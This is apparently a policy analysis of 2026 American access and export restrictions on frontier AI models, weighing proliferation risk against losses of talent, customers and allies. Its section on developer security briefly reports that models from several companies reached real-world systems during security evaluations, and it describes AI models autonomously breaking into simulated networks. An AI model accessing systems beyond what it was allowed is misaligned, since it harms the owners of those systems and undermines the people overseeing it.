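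The department also treated access as an export, contrary to its three advisory opinions. An engineer who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but no weights or source code. The government's best reply is probably that access permits distillation, which gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the human-readable source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

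Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It would support controls on particular answers, such as instructions for making part of a weapon, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

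The military intelligence provision fits the facts better than the rest. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of these models give the government some basis for seeing a risk. But the provision names particular countries, while the letter required licences for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The firm knows of no precedent for using the provision this way.

Kessler told the House committee that the letter went through no interagency review, and that such letters, unlike some licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Congress was also badly informed. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that members who questioned the directive on 18 June had to describe it from "publicly available accounts". On 23 June, a week before the controls ended,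 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

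OpenAI received no known export control letter, and under the executive order it could have refused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which in effect turned a voluntary review into a licence. OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened, and it may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But Kessler's testimony supports this argument. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models and that developers were now aware of this.

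OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days, which was shorter than Anthropic's. It also differed because OpenAI withheld access from the general public regardless of nationality, so an American student had to wait just as a Canadian one did.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They finished at about that time but did not publish the result. On 4 August, the White House met with invited companies to go over it, but other companies had no way to learn what it contained.

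The main public source is another Axios *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

The limit on employees could significantly hinder developers, because engineers normally keep testing and fixing a model until the day of its release, which would be difficult if they couldn't use it for a month. The published details don't include how many employees would lose access or whether nationality would matter. If the limit is the same for all staff, it would be more even-handed than the June letter but possibly more disruptive, because it would affect Americans too.

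In September, a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to release the document. The group's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while working on its own AI laws. The White House still had not published it by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could decide whether a company's safety testers in London see a new model before the public does.

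### The White House accord

On 29 September, the administration presented another agreement with AI companies. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, made four commitments, which at first had no dates. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the agreement raised questions about enforcement.

The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for these controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White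 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Unlike the June letter, the accord addresses the danger of what a model might do by itself, whoever is using it. Its controls are supposed to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the dated commitments mentions foreign employees or exports.

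### What binds developers now

In early December 2026, most of the American measures aimed specifically at frontier developers are promises:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Any company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | Binding |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | None since 30 June |
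| Anthropic's June commitments | Anthropic | Promises, with no published penalty |
| Review before release | Developers of models above a classified threshold | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary, with target dates |

A developer that ignores a voluntary measure breaks no law, but it risks another letter. The government lifted the June controls but did not give up its claim that it can restrict access to a model. Just Security notes that the resolution applied only to those two models, and that any company's next model could face the same treatment. Developers also cannot find out in advance what would prompt a letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fix this by publishing a temporary entry on its control list, with technical thresholds that would apply equally to every company.

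The Indian engineer in San Francisco can therefore use her employer's current models, but her employer cannot promise her access to the next one. A ban on foreigners might also be easier to carry out next time. HSF Kramer reports that after the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. In June, the government could not exclude foreigners without also cutting off American businesses, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to separate users by nationality, a similar order would disrupt Americans much less and could last longer.

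## The case that restrictions are a rational response to proliferation risk

Supporters of domestic restrictions argue that a dangerous capability is easiest to contain while only a few companies have it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities would do great harm if many states, groups or individuals had them.
2. When such a capability first appears, only a few developers have it.
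3. A leak cannot be undone, because nobody can recall copies of a model's weights.
4. Developers would bear only part of the harm from a leak, so they spend too little on preventing one.
5. The state should therefore restrict these developers while they are still few.

The conclusion also depends on restrictions preventing enough leaks to justify their drawbacks. A government could agree that leaks are dangerous and permanent but still reject a travel ban because it expects the ban to stop very few. Also, not every leak is permanent, since a developer can cut off online access for a criminal who misuses its model.

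### The evidence of danger

The best current evidence is about hacking and comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called *cyber ranges* and has models try to break into them without human help.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended test network with a planted entry point. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

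The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This time the testers planted no way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that nobody had left on purpose. Three OpenAI models tried it:

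| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models also did original security research, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools.

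Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended, so the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network, although they had no login details. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

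Because the test was run with the safeguards switched off, its result is a good guide to what someone who stole the model could do with it. A thief can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do. A more serious gap in the evidence is that the test included no security team, which at a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

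Another evaluator, the security company Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, "Elite".

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute says its results support that rating. OpenAI still released the model to the public, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want fewer refusals.

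Abilities like these are also growing quickly. The institute measures the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's work, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every 8 months, which gives less than a threefold increase in a year.

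Criminals do not yet need models this strong. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with widely available hacking software and either cheap open models or illegally resold access. This partly supports the argument for restriction, because it shows that criminals adopt a capability once it is cheap and easy to get. But restricting frontier developers would do little about attacks that use open models, whose weights are already public.

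### Why developers may protect too little

AI companies have good reasons of their own to prevent theft, since their models are worth a great deal of money. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, treats this as a serious argument against government intervention. It adds that several leading developers have published security plans and that many can afford to carry them out.

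A developer has little financial reason to consider other people's losses. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million in lost business and cost everyone else $4.5 billion in damage. A security upgrade that lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $5 million a year to the developer but $50 million a year to society. If the upgrade costs $20 million a year, the developer loses money by buying it, although society would gain. Making developers pay for the damage would help, but only until the company goes bankrupt.

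Competition makes this worse. A company in a race may see security as a delay, and Mitch and colleagues point out that it has even less reason to invest in security if it thinks its rivals are not doing so. They cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to security because of a wish not to slow down. The published plans are not legally binding, and they differ in how they measure a model's abilities and when they call for stronger protection.

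More recent events also suggest that security has not kept up. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In Martin's account no weights leaked, but the incidents show how a developer's mistake can become a problem for the owners of other systems.

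The US government already sets security standards for nuclear plants, the electricity grid and health care, partly because officials did not trust market forces to produce enough protection. The same reasoning supports requiring AI companies to guard their model weights better. The case for stopping researchers from travelling or excluding foreign engineers also depends on how much know-how leaves with people and whether a ban would prevent that, both of which are disputed.

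### Why it matters how many developers there are

The advantage of acting early can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a developer leaks a dangerous capability in a given year, and *n* the number of developers who have it. Each developer gets through the year without a leak with chance 1 − *q*. If leaks are independent, all of them do so with chance (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

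1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The next table shows what happens if a restriction halves *q* from 5% to 2.5%. Both percentages are invented.

| Developers | Chance of a leak at 5% each | Chance of a leak at 2.5% each | Reduction | Reduction per developer restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% | 10.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92.0% | 7.4 points | 0.07 points |

If there are 100 developers, a leak is very likely with or without restrictions. The government would have to restrict twenty times as many companies as it would if there were five, for a smaller total reduction in risk, and each restriction would reduce the risk by about 1/29 as much.

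This comparison assumes that the first leak does nearly all the damage. That is reasonable if the thief posts the weights online, where anybody can download them. But a foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so a later leak to a criminal gang would do further damage. In that case the government should care about the expected number of leaks. Halving *q* lowers this from 0.25 to 0.125 a year with 5 developers and from 5 to 2.5 with 100. The reduction is 0.025 per developer in both cases, so acting early has no special advantage.

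Leaks are probably not independent either. Developers hire each other's staff and buy from some of the same suppliers, so one flaw or one spy could expose several of them. Models from four companies reached outside systems in a single summer, which may also be a sign of shared weaknesses. In the extreme case, where all five leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak is only 5%, and the restriction lowers it by 2.5 percentage points instead of 10.7.

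A government that wants to prevent the first leak should start with the weakest developer, even if another company has the most impressive model. If one developer has a 20% chance of leaking and four others have a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one leak is 23.2%. Halving the risk at the four careful companies lowers that to only 21.6%, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 13.5%. Thieves who find the four careful companies well guarded may also try harder at the fifth.

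A domestic restriction is also limited because it covers only one country's developers. If three of the original five are American and only the United States acts, the risk falls from 22.6% to 16.4%. American officials cannot get the remaining reduction without China.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Most capabilities spread eventually, so the practical aim of a restriction is usually to gain time. A simple rule for deciding whether to impose one is to do so when:

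lead time gained × harm avoided per month of delay > cost of the restriction

The cost includes lost research and sales, engineers who leave for other countries, and defenders who can no longer use the model.

The lead time a restriction gains can be much shorter than the added wait for a leak, because other developers keep working in the meantime. With five developers, halving *q* from 5% to 2.5% raises the average wait for the first leak from 3.9 years to 7.9, if a leak is equally likely at any moment. But if one of the other developers would release the weights of an equally capable model in six months anyway, only leaks in those six months matter, and the restriction delays the spread of the capability by less than six days on average. If the others need two years, the average delay is about ten weeks.

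These differences determine whether the restriction passes the test. If it costs $1 billion, it would have to prevent about $5.5 billion of harm per month of delay in the six-month case, but only about $410 million in the two-year case. The real lead is probably closer to six months than two years, since the AI Security Institute found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025 and closer than that in early 2026. A restriction could do better than this calculation suggests if it also slowed the others down, for example by making distillation harder.

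Delaying proliferation prevents harm only if defenders use the time to fix security flaws. If a hospital's network has the same flaws after a six-month delay, the attack happens six months later and does about as much damage.

Software makers have been patching vulnerabilities quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, patched more than a thousand in October. AI helps to find and fix them. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and the NCSC attributes much of the danger to organisations that neglect basic security measures.

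Small organisations need the most help. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that a coalition of companies help to secure open-source software, small businesses and the old control systems that run water and electricity supplies. It also recommends that Congress pay for repairs by important non-profit groups. OpenAI is spending $1 billion over six months on model access, training and support for utilities, community banks and similar defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI may gain long-term customers from this, but a delay needs to allow time for this kind of work.

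Defenders may also need more time than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted by Martin, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the network it breaks into, but a hospital using an agent to repair its network must make sure nothing stops working.

For this reason, a restriction should leave defenders with access to the model where possible. The American order of June 2026 did not do this. Officials reportedly wanted time to strengthen the government's own systems, which is a good use of a delay, but the shutdown of Mythos 5 took a useful tool away from other organisations that were strengthening theirs.

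### What the supporters would restrict

People who accept much of this argument disagree about what to hold back and from whom. Bostrom (2017) considers several kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is plausibly good in both the short and long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worries him more, because it could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrives. A developer with a large lead can slow down to work on safety, while one that is barely ahead may lose the race if it stops to check its system.

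This gives a reason for secrecy even if no criminal would ever misuse the technology. But the reason is limited, and Bostrom also expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly beneficial. His argument would not support a rule that stopped researchers from publishing safety methods.

In 2019 he described a more general danger, the *vulnerable world*, in which some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation if preventive policing and global governance stay roughly as weak as they are now. If ours is such a world, keeping a technology within a few companies only postpones the disaster unless institutions become much stronger in the meantime. This broadens the point about defenders, and it could justify far more intrusive measures than an export licence.

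Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose main concern was China, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American developers were guarding their secrets far too weakly against Chinese espionage. He wanted them to protect training methods as well as weights, because a rival with the methods could build its own models. He was arguing for keeping a national lead, so his case supports controls on know-how even though those controls would do little to stop ordinary criminals.

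*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws more on arms control. It proposes treating advanced AI chips and weights in a similar way to nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons, which states try to keep away from terrorists. The three think the United States and China share an interest in this despite their rivalry, and they propose managing that rivalry mainly through deterrence. Their nonproliferation policy therefore focuses on rogue groups, which gives a government less reason to exclude an engineer because of nationality than Aschenbrenner's concern about espionage does.

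### When two states both restrict

A restriction can benefit the country that imposes it and still leave everybody worse off. The table below shows an invented case in which two states with frontier developers each choose either to stay open, sharing research and letting people move freely, or to restrict both.

| | State B stays open | State B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **State A stays open** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
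| **State A restricts** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both stay open, each benefits from the other's discoveries and engineers. If only A restricts, it keeps its own secrets and still learns from B. Whatever B does, A does better by restricting, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is open and 2 instead of 1 if B restricts. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both restrict and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed open.

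So far the table leaves out harm from leaks. If leaks from each open state lower each state's payoff by one point, mutual openness gives them only 1 each, because both suffer from two sets of leaks. Mutual restriction still gives them 2 each, so it is now better for both. This is true whenever leaks from each open state lower each state's payoff by more than half a point.

Which version applies depends on what the governments are restricting. Criminals could use a stolen hacking model against hospitals in either country, so both countries gain if both guard their weights. Secrecy about cheaper training methods mostly moves an advantage from one country to the other. China's travel approvals look more like the second case, since officials choose people by their strategic importance. But sharing training methods could push both countries to neglect safety, which is Bostrom's worry about close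 races, so mutual openness about these methods might be worth less than 3.

Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma can do better by making an agreement, if each can check that the other is keeping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher wrote with three colleagues, proposes one that would restrict AI development itself. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on weights. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 high-end ones to be kept in a monitored facility.

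They mainly worry that a developer will build an AI system that nobody can control, which could happen even if the weights are never stolen. Better security would not remove that danger, so they would stop the training runs and research that lead to it. They accept that this would give up useful technology and the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction is far too high. Under the decision rule, preventing harm on that scale would justify almost any sacrifice, so agreement with the proposal depends mostly on whether one accepts the danger and thinks the treaty would reduce it.

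The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limits on training. In later work on verification, Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and stationing auditors inside AI companies, as the United States has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Some of the remaining research could go undetected. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight high-end chips in the world, and researchers have developed many useful training methods with less than that.

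## The case that restrictions defeat their own purpose

Supporters of restrictions accept losing some engineers and sales in order to gain time. Critics reply that these losses shrink the lead the restrictions are meant to protect. They argue that a country leads in AI because researchers want to work there, investors want to fund its companies, and customers worldwide want to use its models. These advantages reinforce one another, since good researchers build models that sell, sales attract investors, and investors' money pays for the chips and salaries that bring in more researchers.

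The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes an exceptional "capture effect" in the United States. American universities attract strong foreign students, and many stay through their most productive years, doing research and building companies in the country. A government that makes foreign engineers feel unwelcome puts that effect at risk.

### How much American AI depends on foreigners

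Critics often say that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET selected 217 researchers by the number and influence of their papers from 2010 to 2021. Fifty of them came from China and 14 from India. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about 74% held university posts when they published, so the figure is a poor guide to who works at AI companies now. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born, but Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public.

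Newer counts cover NeurIPS authors and use the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results of the original 2019 count, which covered 675 authors. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, and The Economist sampled almost 4,000.

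| Share of NeurIPS authors who | 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| took a first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% | about 50% |
| took a first degree in the US | 20% | – | 13% | 12% |
| work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| work in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |

The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from the US. The Carnegie Endowment's count probably puts the Chinese share higher, at about 42%. It reports a rise of four percentage points since 2022, when KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* put the share at 38%. A ban on foreign nationals would not affect all of these people, because some have become permanent residents or citizens.

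These counts probably overstate China's share of the people who can build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work for secretive companies that publish less. It looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that only 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

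The United States still employs many more AI researchers than it educates. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 people in its sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures seem to compare where people studied with where they work now, so they would include people who moved decades ago. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017.

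### What the China Initiative did to American science

The best evidence on how scientists react to government suspicion comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. Many of the cases concerned links to Chinese institutions that scientists had not disclosed on grant applications. The government arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. By then, his research group had dispersed.

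In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, also began asking universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries, and measured how each group's output changed after 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general cut in funding, would cancel out.

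The scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer life science papers than they would have had they followed the other group's trend, and citations of all their work fell by 10.5%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. The data end in 2021, so they leave out any later recovery or decline. Some of the fall in citations may have come from readers in China citing American work less, rather than from a drop in its quality.

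In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and related fields between 2008 and 2019 to compare students with Chinese names to everyone else. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, relative to the others, a fall of about 15%. Among those who came from the top-ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

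Ethnically Chinese students who graduated in the United States became 4% less likely to take their first job there. Researchers already working in the country published 8–11% less and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

Most of these effects began two years before the China Initiative and extended to people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that the main cause was perceived hostility rather than any formal rule. If they are right, a restriction can frighten away people it doesn't cover. But a government cannot use their study to estimate how much damage a particular restriction would do, because the study measures the combined effect of campaign speeches, visa rules, prosecutions and public opinion.

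The evidence on departures is weaker. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Xie's team warns that the sample probably exaggerates the fear, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer. Many more people also think about leaving than actually leave.

Many of those who left might have gone anyway. ICAS's *Coming Home* puts yearly departures at about 900 in 2010, 1,400 in 2015 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures grew about 9% a year before 2015 and 11% a year afterwards, so the hostile period seems to have sped up an existing trend only slightly.

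### How far this carries over to AI companies

The investigations mostly concerned federal research grants, which an engineer at an AI company doesn't need. Chinese immigrants in business may also react differently from academics. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which Flynn and colleagues mention, found that US–China tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder.

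Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-educated AI researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to the long-run rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who come to the United States for doctorates, even though the period included the China Initiative and the pandemic.

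A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Nobody can say whether he would have stayed if the United States had been more welcoming, and researchers often go home for personal reasons.

If the 8–11% fall in output that Flynn and colleagues found applied to the 35% of US-based AI researchers with Chinese first degrees, American AI research would shrink by about 3–4%, as a rough estimate. That loss would matter, but it probably wouldn't be enough on its own to end the United States' lead.

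The greater danger is that fewer people will come from abroad. A decline would take years to show, because a student who chose Toronto over Boston in 2018 might not have joined an AI company until 2023 or later. It would also be hard to attribute to security restrictions, since ordinary immigration policy has the same effect. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

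The June 2026 order went further than the China Initiative in one respect, because it shut foreign engineers out of their own employer's models without any individual grounds for suspicion. If perceived hostility is what drives people away, the order could affect these engineers' career decisions long after they regained access.

### When success means losing the right to leave

China's travel approvals could also discourage talented researchers from returning. Suppose a Chinese student finishing a doctorate in Pittsburgh has job offers from Hangzhou and Singapore. If she goes to Hangzhou and has an ordinary career, she can leave China whenever she likes. But if she does brilliantly, officials may decide that she is strategically important, and she may need permission even for a holiday.

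The approvals therefore place the greatest burden on people who expect to succeed, the people China most wants. A talented student in Beijing also has a reason to go abroad early, before officials take an interest in her. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Alexander Yen warns ambitious scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave.

The numbers so far show no sign of this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The Economist found that 28% of those with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. But nearly all of them decided where to work before the approvals spread to private companies, so the figures cannot show whether the approvals deter anyone.

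The approvals would also have to outweigh researchers' strong reasons for being in China. Recent returnees told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family mattered more to them than long hours and fierce competition. Many of China's best researchers have never worked abroad. The Hoover Institution found that over half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never had an affiliation outside China. Because China trains most of its own experts, it has less to lose if the approvals put off those who live overseas.

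However, stories about confiscated passports could hurt China's efforts to recruit scientists from abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers lucrative research grants to attract them. Stan notes that Chinese AI companies can also keep their engineers by giving them shares, which is gentler than taking their passports.

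### Customers and investors

Developers spend enormous sums on a model before it earns anything, and they count on selling it worldwide. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank explains why the June order threatened those sales: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off". A bank in Frankfurt that builds its customer service on an American model now has a reason to keep a second supplier ready, and its caution affects OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

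Governments have reacted before to the risk that another country would limit their access to a technology. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, although most European governments were American allies.

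Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for it, and the cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year. A worried customer is more likely to switch to an open model that it can run on its own computers, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think this has already started. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as free of borders. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but the model's training must have begun earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% among the top models in 2026. They published these figures less than three weeks after the order, so almost all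 of the growth must have come before it, and low prices and good performance are a simpler explanation.

### Allies, defenders and resilience

The June shutdown also cut off businesses and governments in countries allied with the United States without warning. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Cutting allies off from a model that can find software flaws also harms American security, because Americans and their allies use much of the same software. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers patched it before anyone could exploit it. A similar discovery by a Canadian engineer would protect American hospitals as well as Canadian ones, but a ban on foreign users makes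 such discoveries less likely.

The damage in June was probably small, because the shutdown lasted only 18 days and, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same flaws. A year-long ban on a much stronger model would be more serious, especially if attackers had a comparable model.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This is the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. A hospital, for example, is more resilient if it has patched its computers and keeps backups that an intruder cannot reach. These precautions help whether the attacker uses a stolen American model, a free Chinese one or no AI at all, whereas an access restriction helps only against people who would otherwise have used the restricted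 model.

This is a good reason to spend more on resilience, but it doesn't show that restrictions are a mistake, because a government can do both. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody can bring back the people who die in an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help. The case for keeping the capability away from those who would misuse it gets stronger as the harm gets harder to reverse.

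### Does denial speed up rivals?

Some critics go further and argue that restrictions make rivals stronger. Graylin and Rosenwasser base this argument mainly on the controls on chip exports to China. After three years of tightening controls, Chinese models were closer to American ones than before. They suggest that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper, more self-sufficient technology. They also report that after the US government allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged its AI companies from buying them to steer demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better.

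The trouble with this argument is that China was trying hard to catch up anyway. It had been recruiting scientists from overseas since the early 2000s and was training a large new generation at home. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* credits China's progress to people who never left the country and to the conditions they work in. No one can observe what would have happened without the controls. The gap might have narrowed more slowly, as Graylin and Rosenwasser believe, or faster, because Chinese developers would have had more and better chips.

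Studies of academic research allow such a comparison, and they give little support to the idea that denial helps the other side. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimate that the China Initiative reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among China-based scientists who had relied on American research. Neither study found a gain, but both measure the loss of contact with American scientists, and a shortage of chips could push companies to innovate in ways that a shortage of co-authors does not.

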